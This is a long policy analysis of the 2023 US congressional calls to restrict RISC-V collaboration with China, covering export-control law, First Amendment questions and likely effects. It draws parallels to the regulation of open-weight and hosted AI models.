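# The 2023 congressional calls to restrict RISC-V, and what they show about controlling open-weight AI

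## What RISC-V is and what lawmakers asked for in 2023

RISC-V (pronounced "risk five") is a published standard for computer processors that anyone may use without a licence fee. It began in 2010 as a university project in California, and by 2023 companies in the United States, Europe and China were building chips based on it. In October and November of that year, members of the US Congress urged the Commerce Department to restrict American work on RISC-V with Chinese organisations. They feared that a free standard would let China get around American controls on chip technology. The department opened a review, and no restriction appears to have followed.

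The case is relevant to AI policy because open-weight models are similarly hard to control. An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its weights. *Two Loops* (2026), by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, describes weights as the learned parameters that determine how a model processes information. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model, even if the developer keeps the training data and code private.

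### The standard and what people build on it

An instruction set architecture (ISA) is the specification of the commands a processor understands. Programmers seldom write these commands themselves. Instead, a program called a compiler translates their code into them. In RISC-V, the ordinary command to add two numbers is a pattern of 32 bits. Ten of those bits identify the two registers (small stores inside the processor) that hold the numbers, five more identify the register that will receive the sum, and the rest mark the command as an addition. The basic 32-bit version of RISC-V has only 40 commands. Optional extensions add more, such as those for multiplication or for working on many numbers at once.

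Software compiled for one ISA will not run directly on a processor that uses another, which gives the owner of a popular ISA considerable power. Most phones use a design from the British company Arm, and companies need a licence from Arm to build compatible processors. RISC-V has no such owner. In *RISC-V*, a blog post he wrote as chief technology officer of the body that maintains the standard, Himelstein (2023) compared it to Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and the internet protocol TCP/IP, which are also shared conventions. RISC-V is a convention between software and hardware.

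Participants in the Washington debate often conflated four things called RISC-V. One is the specification, a set of documents that RISC-V International publishes under permanently open licences. RISC-V International is a Swiss-based non-profit whose members develop and approve the standard, and it supplies no hardware. RISC-V is therefore an open standard, meaning a published specification that anyone may implement, in products that may be open or proprietary.

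A processor design is separate from the specification and takes far more work. The specification defines what an addition instruction must do, but engineers still have to devise circuits that do it quickly and without wasting power. Some groups give their designs away, while others, such as the California startup SiFive and the Chinese company Alibaba, develop them commercially.

Turning a design into a chip takes a factory and very specialised machines, and American export controls already applied at this stage. In 2022 the United States restricted exports of certain chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Those restrictions did not cover chip architectures, as the Washington think tank CSIS noted in *What RISC-V Means for the Future of Chip Development*.

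Members of RISC-V International help write the standard by joining working groups and voting on changes, and member organisations may put the RISC-V trademark on their products. But a company does not need to be a member to build a RISC-V chip, and one that left would still have the standard's documents.

### From Berkeley to Switzerland

Krste Asanović, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, started RISC-V in May 2010 with two graduate students, Yunsup Lee and Andrew Waterman. They worked in a laboratory that Intel and Microsoft were funding with $10 million over five years to study parallel computing. According to RISC-V International's history, the sponsors never asked for an instruction set. The team published its first manual in May 2011, which effectively put the encoding of the instructions into the public domain. They filed no patents because the instruction set drew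 on ideas that were at least 40 years old. RISC-V International says the standard is attractive because software can be written for it once and anyone may build hardware to it, not because it offers new chip technology.

Accounts differ slightly on what the Pentagon funded. RISC-V International holds that the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research arm, did not fund the original definition of the ISA. A DARPA photonics programme paid for some of the early work on building processors, and between 2013 and 2018 the agency helped to fund a second Berkeley laboratory that built several RISC-V processors. The acknowledgements in RISC-V International's *RISC-V Privileged ISA Specification*, however, list two DARPA programmes among the sponsors of both the architecture and its implementations. On either account, DARPA was supporting basic research at a university,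 and the standard terms of such grants allow researchers to publish their results worldwide.

In 2015 the project passed to a new non-profit, the RISC-V Foundation, with 36 founding members. By 2019 it had more than 325 members, including Qualcomm, Alibaba and Huawei, and its chief executive, Calista Redmond, announced that it would leave the United States. Reuters' *US-based chip-tech group moving to Switzerland over trade curb fears* reports her explanation that the foundation had faced no restrictions so far, but members around the world had told her they would be more comfortable if it were incorporated elsewhere. The board approved the move unanimously. Redmond declined to name the members who had prompted it. The foundation incorporated in Switzerland in March 2020 as RISC-V International.

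Lawmakers later suggested that the foundation had moved to avoid American restrictions. RISC-V International denies that it was reacting to any one country or government and points out that there were no restrictions on RISC-V to avoid. But it also writes that the move "alleviates uncertainty going forward", and its members were uncertain about trade policy, so the two accounts differ less than they seem to.

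American firms took up RISC-V mostly because they could build processors without paying for an ISA and could add their own instructions for special tasks. Google said it would make Android work on RISC-V chips, and Qualcomm joined a group of European automotive firms to develop them. In May 2023 Google, Nvidia and others launched a joint project to speed up RISC-V software development. RISC-V appealed to Chinese firms for the same reasons, and also because it needs no licence, while Washington can interfere with a licence from Arm or an American company. Ni Guangnan, a senior figure at the Chinese Academy of Engineering, openly tied the standard to China's aim of technological self-reliance.

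### The statements of October 2023

On 6 October 2023 Reuters reported that several members of Congress wanted the Biden administration to act on RISC-V. The report, which The Standard carried in Hong Kong, called this the first major effort to constrain American companies' work on the technology. Four lawmakers gave Reuters separate statements, and they did not all ask for the same thing.

Mike Gallagher, the Republican chairman of the House select committee on China, made the most specific proposal. He wanted the Commerce Department to require any American person or company to get an export licence before "engaging with PRC (People's Republic of China) entities on RISC-V technology". Read literally, his proposal would require an American engineer to get a licence before discussing the standard with a colleague at Huawei, even if they discussed only public documents.

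Michael McCaul, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, accused the Chinese Communist Party of abusing RISC-V to get around American dominance in the intellectual property behind chip design. He wanted action from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls on commercial and dual-use technology, and said he would pursue legislation if it did not act. Marco Rubio, then a Republican senator, called for broader export controls that would cover China's open-source chip architecture, and warned that China would otherwise one day lead the world in chip design.

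Senator Mark Warner, the only Democrat among the four, feared that export-control law was not equipped to deal with open-source technology at all, whether in chips or in AI. He called for "a dramatic paradigm shift" but did not describe one. Gallagher's proposal, by contrast, assumed that the Commerce Department already had the power he wanted it to use.

The department did not commit to any action. A spokesperson told Reuters that BIS was constantly reviewing technology and threats and how best to apply its controls. SiFive, whose business depends on the standard, was already objecting loudly.

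### The November letter

Within four weeks, a larger group had written to Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo. Gallagher's committee, the House Select Committee on the CCP (2023), released the letter, dated 1 November, on 2 November.

Eighteen lawmakers signed the letter (17 representatives and Rubio), five of them Democrats. Nellis (2023) gives the same count in his Reuters report, *US lawmakers press Biden for plans on Chinese use of open chip*. The House Select Committee on the CCP's web page, *Letter to Secretary Raimondo on Safeguarding American Chip Design* (2023), lists only 17 because it omits André Carson, an Indiana Democrat whose name is in the letter's signature block. Neither McCaul nor Warner signed.

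The signatories put five questions to Raimondo and wanted answers by 1 December 2023:

- What was the administration's plan to keep China from dominating RISC-V and exploiting that position?
- What security risks came with the spread of RISC-V, and how did existing policies on open-source technology in sensitive systems deal with them?
- How was the administration working with American companies on those risks?
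- How could it use Executive Order 14017, on securing America's supply chains, against risks to cybersecurity and to American industry?
- What would Chinese dominance in RISC-V hardware mean for internet-connected devices and critical infrastructure?

The signatories raised the idea of a licence requirement in the body of the letter, not in the five questions. They wrote that the government "has authorities" under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to make Americans obtain a licence before engaging with China on RISC-V "or other instruction set architecture". They argued that licensing would show the government what Americans were doing with Chinese partners and stop companies from passing on expertise without approval. A shorter version, which the committee posted under the heading *Gallagher, Rubio, Select Committee Members Urge Sec. Raimondo to Safeguard American Chip* (2023), says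 more bluntly that the government "should leverage" those authorities, and omits the reference to other instruction sets.

In the letter, the lawmakers based their proposal for export licences on the 2018 act and mentioned an existing executive order only in their question about supply chains. Nellis merged these two parts of the letter in reporting that the lawmakers had asked how the order might be used to impose export licences.

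The signatories also urged the United States to build an open-source community with its allies while making sure China could not benefit from the work. This request makes more sense if it refers to know-how rather than the specification, since a standard that some countries may not read or use is no longer open. Most of the letter is also about engineers and the advice they give.

The evidence in the letter is more mixed, and in presenting it the signatories confuse different meanings of RISC-V. They wrote that China had "reportedly" accounted for half of all RISC-V chips shipped in 2022, a figure about manufactured chips that they took from a Chinese magazine article by Ni, himself an advocate of the technology. The figure also doesn't show how advanced the chips were, and RISC-V is especially common in the small controllers inside everyday devices. Their example of Biren, a Chinese AI chip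 company on the Entity List (the BIS list of foreign organisations to which exports of controlled items need a licence), concerns processor design. Their complaint that Chinese firms increasingly dominated a "RISC-V Alliance" concerns membership, and they supported it by citing the member list of RISC-V International. A licence rule for Americans would affect joint design work and activity within RISC-V International, but not a Chinese team designing its own processor from the published documents.

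### What came of it

The Commerce Department replied in April 2024, more than four months after the deadline. According to a Reuters report published by Free Malaysia Today, *US reviews risks of China's use of RISC-V chip technology* (2024), the department wrote that it was reviewing the potential risks and assessing whether any action within its powers could address them. It added that it would need to be careful not to harm American companies in the international groups that work on RISC-V. Earlier controls on exporting 5G technology to China had already created obstacles for American firms in international standards bodies that included Chinese firms, and had put American leadership in the field at risk.

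Warner raised the subject again under the next administration, in a letter of 30 September 2025 to Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS. Warner (2025) wrote that Chinese firms now made up nearly half of RISC-V International's board, including Huawei and the chip designer Phytium, both on the Entity List. He asked BIS to look harder at organisations that give Chinese firms a role in governance. He also asked it to consider using its authority over deemed exports (releases of controlled technology to foreign persons inside the United States) where American firms contribute to projects that listed Chinese firms help to govern. Finally, he asked BIS to identify the open-source and open-standard bodies in important fields and to write guidance for American companies on joining them and using their technology.

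Warner's concern with who sits on the board is narrower than Gallagher's 2023 proposal, which would have required a licence for any dealings with Chinese entities on RISC-V. The press release, Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Warner Pushes Trump Administration to Address U.S. Companies Enabling PRC Technology Advances* (2025), is clearer than the letter about the limits of his concern. In it, Warner encouraged BIS to keep treating most open-source technology as outside its rules, and criticised only company-led membership bodies that he thought were open source "in name only".

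Three weeks later an opinion piece in The Washington Times (2025) still called on the government to extend export controls to American companies' work on RISC-V. No such rule seems to have come since. Web and news searches up to early December 2026 found no BIS rule, bill in Congress or provision of the annual defence bill on RISC-V. The searches did not directly cover Congress.gov, the official database of bills, or the full Federal Register, where agencies publish their rules, so they could have missed an obscure bill or a minor provision.

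Congress is still interested in Chinese chips. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from the office of Sen. Jim Banks, who had signed the 2023 letter as a representative, lists three proposals on AI chips and the equipment for making them that were likely to enter the Senate's defence bill. By November 2026 lawmakers were pressing for at least four chip-export bills, as Reuters reported in *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). That month the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which restricts chip exports to overseas data centres that sell large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. RISC-V does not appear in the rule's summary.

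## Whether published technology can be export-controlled

Gallagher wanted Americans to get an export licence before working with Chinese organisations on RISC-V. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which BIS enforces, currently require no licence for the RISC-V specification because they exclude most published technology. BIS has more power over related work by Americans, such as helping to write a new part of the specification or selling a processor design based on it. But BIS has repeatedly loosened its rules on standards work since its 2019 restrictions on Huawei disrupted American firms' work in standards bodies.

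### What the rules cover

The EAR apply to goods, software and technology, where "technology" means roughly the information needed to develop, make or use a product. Under the August 2026 text of the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, everything in the United States and everything of American origin, wherever it is, is "subject to the EAR" unless a specific exclusion applies. Exporters need a licence only if another part of the rules requires one, usually because of what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it or what they will do with it. BIS lists the more sensitive items on its Commerce Control List and gives the label EAR99 to everything else that is subject to the rules.

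An export is a shipment or transmission out of the United States by any means, so emailing design files to Shanghai is an export. Releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States is a deemed export, which BIS treats as an export to the country where that person most recently held citizenship or permanent residency. Showing someone a drawing or talking about it can be a release if it reveals controlled technology. Deemed-export rules do not cover releases to US citizens or permanent residents, or releases of object code, the machine-readable form that a compiler produces from source code.

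Under the published exclusion, technology or software is not subject to the EAR once it has been made "available to the public without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Posting a document on a public website, putting it in a public library or handing it out at an open conference is enough. Submitting an article to a journal also counts, if the author intends it to become public on acceptance. The exclusion covers only the information, so a chip that a company builds from a public specification is still subject to the EAR.

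BIS has made two exceptions to this exclusion. Published encryption software stays under the EAR unless it meets extra conditions, and posting encryption source code where people abroad can download it can be an export. Files that a 3D printer or machine tool can use directly to make a gun also stay under the EAR after someone posts them online. BIS could presumably write further exceptions, since this part of the EAR sets out how much of its legal authority the government has used, which may be less than all of it.

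The Entity List names foreign organisations and people whom the government reasonably believes to be involved, or likely to become involved, in activities against American security or foreign policy. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's rule, each entry specifies which items need a licence when the listed party takes part in a deal. But the list applies only to items subject to the EAR, so Huawei, which is on the list, can still download the RISC-V specification.

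US-person controls restrict what Americans do, even if they transfer nothing that is subject to the EAR. *Restrictions on specific activities of "U.S. persons"*, in the government's online code of regulations (eCFR), requires Americans to have a licence to "support" foreign nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons programmes, with some differences by country. They also need a licence to support military-intelligence bodies in China and several other countries. Support includes any service or job that they know may help these programmes or bodies.

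BIS has used the same provision for the chip industry. Americans need a licence to ship or service certain foreign-made items for advanced chip production in China. The chip controls exempt published information, unlike the weapons and military-intelligence rules. They also exempt individuals who work for companies based in the United States or certain other countries, unless the company has a Chinese majority owner. As these rules are worded, an American who explained public RISC-V documents to a Chinese military-intelligence agency might already need a licence, but one who explained them to a chipmaker would not.

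### A download, a sale and a conversation

The approved RISC-V specification is public, so it falls outside the EAR even when a Chinese firm on the Entity List downloads it. A control on US persons would not stop the download either, because no American takes part in it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concluded that BIS cannot stop RISC-V International from publishing standards or admitting Chinese companies, because the organisation is based in Switzerland. BIS could try to remove instruction sets from the exclusion for published material, as it did with encryption software and gun files, but people all over the world already have copies.

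A sale is much easier to control. If an American firm sells a finished processor design to a Chinese company, the exclusion for published technology does not apply, even if the design follows a public standard, because the firm has kept the design itself private. Sending the files is an export, and BIS can require a licence because of the design's performance, the buyer or the intended use. A design for a simple household controller might need no licence if the buyer is an ordinary company, but it would need one if the buyer is Huawei. BIS can also hold the American seller responsible.

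If an American engineer discusses an unpublished draft of a RISC-V extension in a working group with Chinese members, the conversation usually falls outside the EAR too under the current rules. BIS excludes technology that people release to develop a standard, if they intend to publish the standard and the technology is either EAR99 or on the control list only for anti-terrorism reasons. The exclusion also covers a few other items, mostly for cryptography. RISC-V appears to fit BIS's definition of a standard, which covers any document that sets out technical characteristics of products for common and repeated use. Sharing more sensitive know-how in a working group would still need a licence if the control list required one, whether the recipient was a member in Beijing (an export) or a Chinese visitor in California (a deemed export).

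BIS could restrict such conversations by narrowing the exclusion or by writing a new US-person control. Kevin Wolf, an export-control lawyer who served in the Commerce Department under President Obama, said in the October 2023 report carried by The Standard that regulating open discussion is rarer than regulating physical products, but not impossible. He thought the existing rules on chip exports could help provide a legal framework. CSET called regulating RISC-V "legally tenuous". The only clear option it saw for BIS was to use US-person controls to restrict American firms' part in developing the standard, and it doubted that this would hinder China much.

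The existing chip controls would be an awkward model for such a rule. BIS justified them by saying that the restricted activities could support weapons of mass destruction, which would be harder to argue for a general standard that companies also use in household devices. If BIS also copied the exemptions from those controls, the new rule would not cover public documents or most engineers at American companies. Gallagher wanted to cover every American person and company, so BIS would have to write a considerably broader rule.

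### How the Huawei listing led to an exemption

BIS has restricted conversations in standards bodies before, apparently without intending to. In May 2019 it put Huawei on the Entity List, and by the end of the year it had added 114 of the company's foreign affiliates. Huawei remained active in many of the international bodies where American companies worked on telecoms standards, so an American engineer who shared unpublished technical information there could be making an unlicensed export. According to CSET, the controls forced American firms out of critical standards bodies for a time.

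BIS tried to repair this in stages. In May 2019 it issued a temporary licence that allowed some work with Huawei on 5G standards, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *Commerce Department Removes Key Export Control Barriers for U.S. Industry Participants*. In August it added an advisory opinion, which it replaced with a rule in June 2020. Thompson Hine's *Commerce Announces New Rule Targeting Huawei to Facilitate U.S. Technology Standards Development* (2020) explains that the rule let companies disclose technology to Huawei without a licence if the technology had not needed one for Huawei before the listing and the disclosure was to develop a standard, not for commercial purposes. BIS's *Release of "Technology" to Certain Entities on the Entity List* (2020) cites American technological leadership as the reason for wanting companies to be able to work in standards bodies.

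But the rule covered only Huawei and its affiliates. HSToday, a homeland-security news site, reported that companies told BIS they were still unsure about standards bodies with other listed members. In September 2022 BIS extended the exemption to everyone on the Entity List and to some cryptographic technology, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Controls Relaxed to Aid Participation in Standards-Related Activities*.

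In July 2024 BIS went further and removed these releases from the EAR. According to its *Standards-Related Activities and the Export Administration Regulations* (2024), it wanted to keep export controls, and companies' worries about complying with them, from impeding American participation and leadership. Three months earlier, the Commerce Department had told Congress it was reviewing the risks of RISC-V. The new rule made it harder to treat work on a RISC-V draft as an export.

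### Closed and published model weights

The same exclusion for published technology applies to AI models. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which put the weights of certain advanced closed models on the Commerce Control List for the first time, under the classification number 4E091. That entry does not cover published weights. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) gives the practical reason that nobody can contain the distribution of weights once they are published. *AI Export Controls* (Cremean, 2025) found that existing controls on AI software covered only niche, closed-weight systems.

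Under the rule, BIS can treat a closed model's weights as subject to the EAR even if a developer produced them abroad, provided that the developer used a facility with certain controlled chips. This includes models modified by fine-tuning (further training) or quantisation (storing the weights less precisely to save memory). If BIS enforced the rule, an American developer might need a licence to send a model's weights to a Chinese partner but no longer need one after posting them publicly.

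However, BIS does not enforce the rule. On 13 May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind and replace the rule, and would not enforce it in the meantime. A year later it had still not formally rescinded it. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, whether the announcement was itself a rule under the Congressional Review Act. The act requires agencies to send new rules to Congress before they can take effect.

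The GAO decided on 12 May 2026 that the planned rescission was not yet a final action it could review, but that the instruction not to enforce was a rule, which BIS had not sent to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury concluded that the AI Diffusion Rule remained legally in effect and warned exporters that they might still face some risk, since the statute of limitations is five years. The provision on foreign-produced weights was still in the EAR in August 2026. The department had only announced that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule, though some legal commentary describes the whole rule as rescinded.

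### Whether access to a hosted model is an export

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it shut off both models for everyone. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls the order the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

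The order followed a report, said to be from Amazon, of a way around Fable 5's safeguards (a jailbreak). David Sacks, the White House's former AI lead, said the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon operable. Anthropic said the jailbreak exposed only a handful of minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and other public models shared.

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS impose a licence requirement on a single company without first publishing a rule for comment. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter cited a regulation on military-intelligence users in particular countries, although the order covered foreigners of every nationality. Commerce also relied on a provision of the 2018 act that allows interim controls on emerging technology.

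The legal dispute is whether using a hosted model transfers anything that the EAR control. Anthropic's users sent prompts to its servers and got replies, but never received the weights. Commerce's best argument is probably that access could give away some of the model's capability through distillation, in which people ask a model a huge number of questions and train their own model on the answers. Rozenshtein also suggests that some answers may themselves be controlled technology because they contain information necessary to develop tools for cyberattacks. This argument would better support blocking dangerous answers than blocking all foreign access.

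The arguments on the other side fit the existing rules better. BIS wrote in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the EAR. The Harvard Law Review essay also compares distillation to reverse engineering. BIS does not treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export, even though programmers can sometimes reconstruct source code from it. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not adequately cover it. But Cremean finds that judges generally defer to agencies on export controls, so Commerce might still win in court.

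The essay also suggests that Anthropic could rely on the exclusion for published technology. This argument seems weaker, because the exclusion covers technology that the public can freely pass on, and Anthropic has kept its weights private.

A company sued over the directive on 23 June. A few days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick eased the restriction on Mythos 5 in a letter. Listed companies and agencies, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees could now use the model without a licence. But the letter still referred to "deemed exports", and Reddie notes that it left open what counts as an export.

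Commerce could make Anthropic withdraw the models because they ran on servers Anthropic controlled. A developer that has published its weights cannot take them back from people who have downloaded them. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. One obvious chokepoint is before publication.

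### Whether the government can license publication

Requiring a licence to publish would raise a First Amendment problem, because American courts are especially suspicious of rules that make people get permission before they speak. The best-known case began in the 1990s, when the State Department refused to let Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, publish an encryption algorithm, either as an academic paper or as source code. Bernstein won in the district court and then before a panel of the Ninth Circuit, which reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas much as mathematicians use equations. But the court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government settled before the court could rule again. The withdrawn opinion has no legal force, though other courts often cite it.

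Two later decisions do have legal force. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit also held that the First Amendment protects source code. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit agreed but still upheld a ban on distributing a program that broke the copy protection on DVDs.

Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that weights differ from source code because they are billions of numbers that even a skilled engineer cannot read, and because people use them mainly to make a computer do something. He allows for exceptions, such as someone who distributes weights to protest regulation, though even then the government might win. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) takes a similar view, that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights.

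Others think the models themselves have a claim to protection. An essay in Lawfare, a legal-affairs publication, argues that language models are models of "pure speech", so restrictions on them should face strict scrutiny, the hardest test for a law to pass. Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, focuses on the outputs, arguing that Americans have a right to receive ideas whatever their source and that developers make expressive choices when they select training data and set guardrails. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* disputes that outputs are communications from one human to another, but concedes that weights and outputs may have some First Amendment protection.

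Rozenshtein replies that even if people have a right to use AI models, most use hosted models and do not need the weights. That argument was stronger in 2024 than after June 2026, when the government restricted access to hosted models too. In October 2026 Vagle, in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, still considered it unclear whether weights are speech, but recommended building First Amendment protections into any licensing system regardless. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, concludes that the Supreme Court's rulings leave the federal government little room to regulate open-weight models.

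None of these writers discusses RISC-V, but the constitutional objection to controlling it is probably stronger than the objection to controlling model weights. The specification is a document for engineers to read, so it is more like Bernstein's academic paper than a file of weights. Working-group discussions are ordinary technical speech. So are conversations about the public documents, for which Gallagher's proposal would also have required a licence.

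## Whether the restriction would have slowed China

A licence requirement would probably have slowed China only slightly, because Chinese firms could still have used the published standard and developed it with partners outside the United States. It might have hurt American companies more than Chinese ones. But the policy groups that reached these conclusions argued mainly from how standards work and did not estimate the size of either effect.

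The lawmakers did not set out their case step by step, but it depends on four claims:

- Western ownership of chip-design technology gives the United States a chokepoint over China.
- RISC-V lets China get around that chokepoint.
- American work on RISC-V speeds up China's progress by a meaningful amount.
- Withdrawing that work would cost China more than the United States.

All four have to hold. For example, if China could develop RISC-V just as fast without American help, a restriction would achieve little, even if RISC-V was very useful to China.

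### Whether chip design is a chokepoint

The House Select Committee on the CCP called Western dominance of chip design a "chokepoint", and its letter named Arm, Intel and AMD. A case from 2022 supports this. The news site Rappler, citing the Financial Times, reported that Alibaba could not buy Arm's most advanced designs, the Neoverse V series, because Arm expected the American and British governments to refuse export licences. This was the first known time Arm had decided it could not export its best designs to China. Amazon was already using Neoverse V in its own server chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's Access to Arm's Advanced Chip Designs Limited by U.S. Export Controls*, and so had an advantage over Alibaba's cloud business.

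However, Arm withheld a finished processor design, not its instruction set. Alibaba had already built a 128-core server chip around a different Arm-compatible core. Arm and Intel also publish the documents describing their instruction sets, but very few firms can turn them into competitive processors. *The US-China Tech Conflict Fractures Global Technical Standards* (2024), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, gives the example of two older chips, Intel's Pentium and AMD's Athlon, which used nearly identical versions of one instruction set but had radically different internal designs. Most of the West's advantage therefore comes from designing and making good chips. Owning the instruction set adds a legal right to turn customers away, which is the only part of the advantage that RISC-V removes.

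### What RISC-V lets China avoid

CSET doubted in 2024 that this legal right mattered much yet. American controls targeted specialised AI chips, and companies such as Nvidia and AMD typically write their own instruction sets for these chips. A Chinese company designing an AI chip could do the same, so the free RISC-V standard gave it no obvious way around the controls. RISC-V matters more for general-purpose processors (CPUs), whose designers usually license an instruction set from Arm or Intel.

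CSET thought the threat lay in the future. It expected BIS to leave its performance limits unchanged while ordinary processors improved, until even phone and laptop CPUs needed a licence for export to China. A free instruction set would then help Chinese firms design their own substitutes.

The Arm episode suggests that this future had partly arrived by 2022, since the controls on supercomputers had already kept Alibaba from getting some CPU designs. AI chips and RISC-V have also become harder to separate. In RISC-V International's *RISC-V Annual Report 2025* (2026), Asanović writes that almost every new AI accelerator project he has seen uses RISC-V. He co-founded SiFive, so he is not a neutral observer, and a RISC-V core inside an AI chip may do only supporting work. Nvidia, for example, shipped a billion RISC-V cores in 2024, but it adopted them for tasks such as power management and security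 inside its graphics chips.

CSET's expectation that controls would only get tighter now looks less likely to hold. In January 2026, BIS stopped presuming it would deny licence applications for certain advanced AI chips going to China and began judging them case by case, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026). The chips still need a licence.

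RISC-V also does not help China manufacture chips. ITIF argued that even if China's designs were as good as the best, its chips would not perform as well without access to the most advanced factories. The United States can restrict the manufacture of RISC-V chips just as it does for other chips. China's designs were apparently also behind in 2024. American industry experts told ITIF that China was only a few years into work that usually takes more than a decade.

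Chinese designers have made progress since. The Chinese technology site MyDrivers (2026) reports that Alibaba's XuanTie C950 runs at up to 3.2 gigahertz and scores above 70 on SPECint2006, an old test of general computing speed. These figures are evidence about design, but they don't show how many such chips Alibaba can get made or in what kind of factory.

Serge Leef of DARPA was more alarmed. CSIS's *Sustaining Standards Leadership* quotes him as saying that Chinese firms "can now save 20 years of engineering". This seems too strong if he meant the specification, since Chinese firms still have to design the processors. It would be more plausible if he meant complete processor designs that others give away, but a licence rule for Americans could not recall those either.

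### How much American work helps China

The lawmakers wrote that American expertise was being "funneled" to China through RISC-V International. They gave no example of a technology that had leaked this way, and ITIF found that no specific incident had prompted their concern.

RISC-V International had already answered the general charge on 9 October 2023, three days after Reuters reported the first calls for a restriction. It said that its published standards "contain no more information" than the owners of proprietary instruction sets publish, and that companies compete on the products they build. ITIF adds that companies have good reason to keep anything sensitive out of a free standard, because they have to give away whatever they contribute.

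This is a convincing answer to the fear of leaked secrets, but a weaker one to the fear that Americans are doing useful work for China. Processors need compilers, operating systems and programming languages that run well on them, and American companies pay for some of this software. For instance, the joint software project that Google, Nvidia and others launched in 2023 has funded work on the languages Go and Java. In 2025, Nvidia announced that it would make CUDA, its widely used software for programming graphics chips, work with RISC-V processors. An opinion piece in The Washington Times (2025) complained that this strengthened the ecosystem China was building, which is hard to dispute.

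But it isn't clear that Gallagher's rule would have stopped this kind of help. He wanted to require a licence for "engaging" with Chinese organisations, and an engineer who posts code for the whole world may not be engaging with anyone in particular. The China Project's *U.S. restriction on Chinese use of open-source microchip tech* says the rule could cover making RISC-V innovations freely available worldwide. On that reading, it would have affected much of the software that American chip companies need for their own products.

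ITIF's position on the meetings is slightly awkward. It holds that the standard involves no sensitive technology, yet it warns that Americans who left would be at a disadvantage because they would no longer understand why certain instructions worked as they did. If that understanding is valuable, Chinese engineers presumably gain some of it from Americans now, so it matters which side learns more.

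The lawmakers' claim depends on how much of the RISC-V standard or its software Americans wrote, which membership figures do not measure. Moore (2026), in a presentation for RISC-V International, divides the organisation's members equally between Asia, the Americas and Europe. According to MyDrivers, it had 89 Chinese and 87 American member organisations by October 2026, together 42% of the total. Some of the technical work is Chinese. In August 2026 the board approved a memory-protection extension led by a team from Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Andrea Gallo, RISC-V International's chief executive, said in 2025 that he saw the same level of expertise and contribution everywhere (Design & Reuse, *RISC-V Solidifies Presence in China as Global Momentum Builds*, 2025), but he has an obvious interest in saying so.

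American help probably matters most for finished processor designs. Kevin Krewell, an analyst at TIRIAS Research, told The China Project that Washington could do very little to stop Chinese companies building RISC-V processors but could stop SiFive from licensing fast ones to them. BIS can restrict such licensing without a special rule on RISC-V.

### Who would have lost more

CSET expected work on the standard to continue abroad if American firms had to leave, and doubted that China's designers would be much worse off. American startups might move overseas or incorporate there from the start. Larger companies might return to proprietary instruction sets that suited them less well, and could become less competitive with Chinese designers.

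ITIF thought RISC-V might split into an American version and one for everybody else. If it did, American chipmakers would have to design for both, and makers of compilers and other tools would probably serve the larger global market first. CSIS also expected American firms to lose their influence over how the standard develops.

Andrew "bunnie" Huang, an American hardware designer, made the small company's case in an open letter to the White House, bunnie studios' *Regarding Proposed US Restrictions on RISC-V*. The processor design he uses comes from the European Union, so it would still exist under a restriction, but he could be stopped from sharing his improvements. He warned that firms with any exposure to the Chinese market might have to pay royalties to Arm, a non-American company, and that teachers might drop RISC-V for fear of accidentally teaching someone from an embargoed organisation.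 Jack Kang, a senior vice president at SiFive, compared restricting work on RISC-V to telling people they could not work on the internet.

Some of these critics had money at stake. SiFive sells RISC-V designs and could lose Chinese customers. Huang's products, by his own account, depend on the standard, and RISC-V International exists to promote it. Intel and Arm, by contrast, could gain if a restriction disrupted RISC-V. The think tanks have no such direct stake, and CSIS states that no direct sponsorship paid for its 2025 paper. But their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent findings would be, because the CSIS paper draws on CSET's article and repeats much of ITIF's reasoning.

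The critics mostly assume that a policy has failed if it slows American companies. In *Understanding “RISC-y Business”*, the lawyer Kyle Mitchell explains why a government might still want to limit American participation in an open standard. In his simplified model, sharing technology makes the leaders advance faster but also keeps their rivals close behind. The faster progress is worth it in calm times, but when war seems possible, a government may prefer slower progress and a safer lead.

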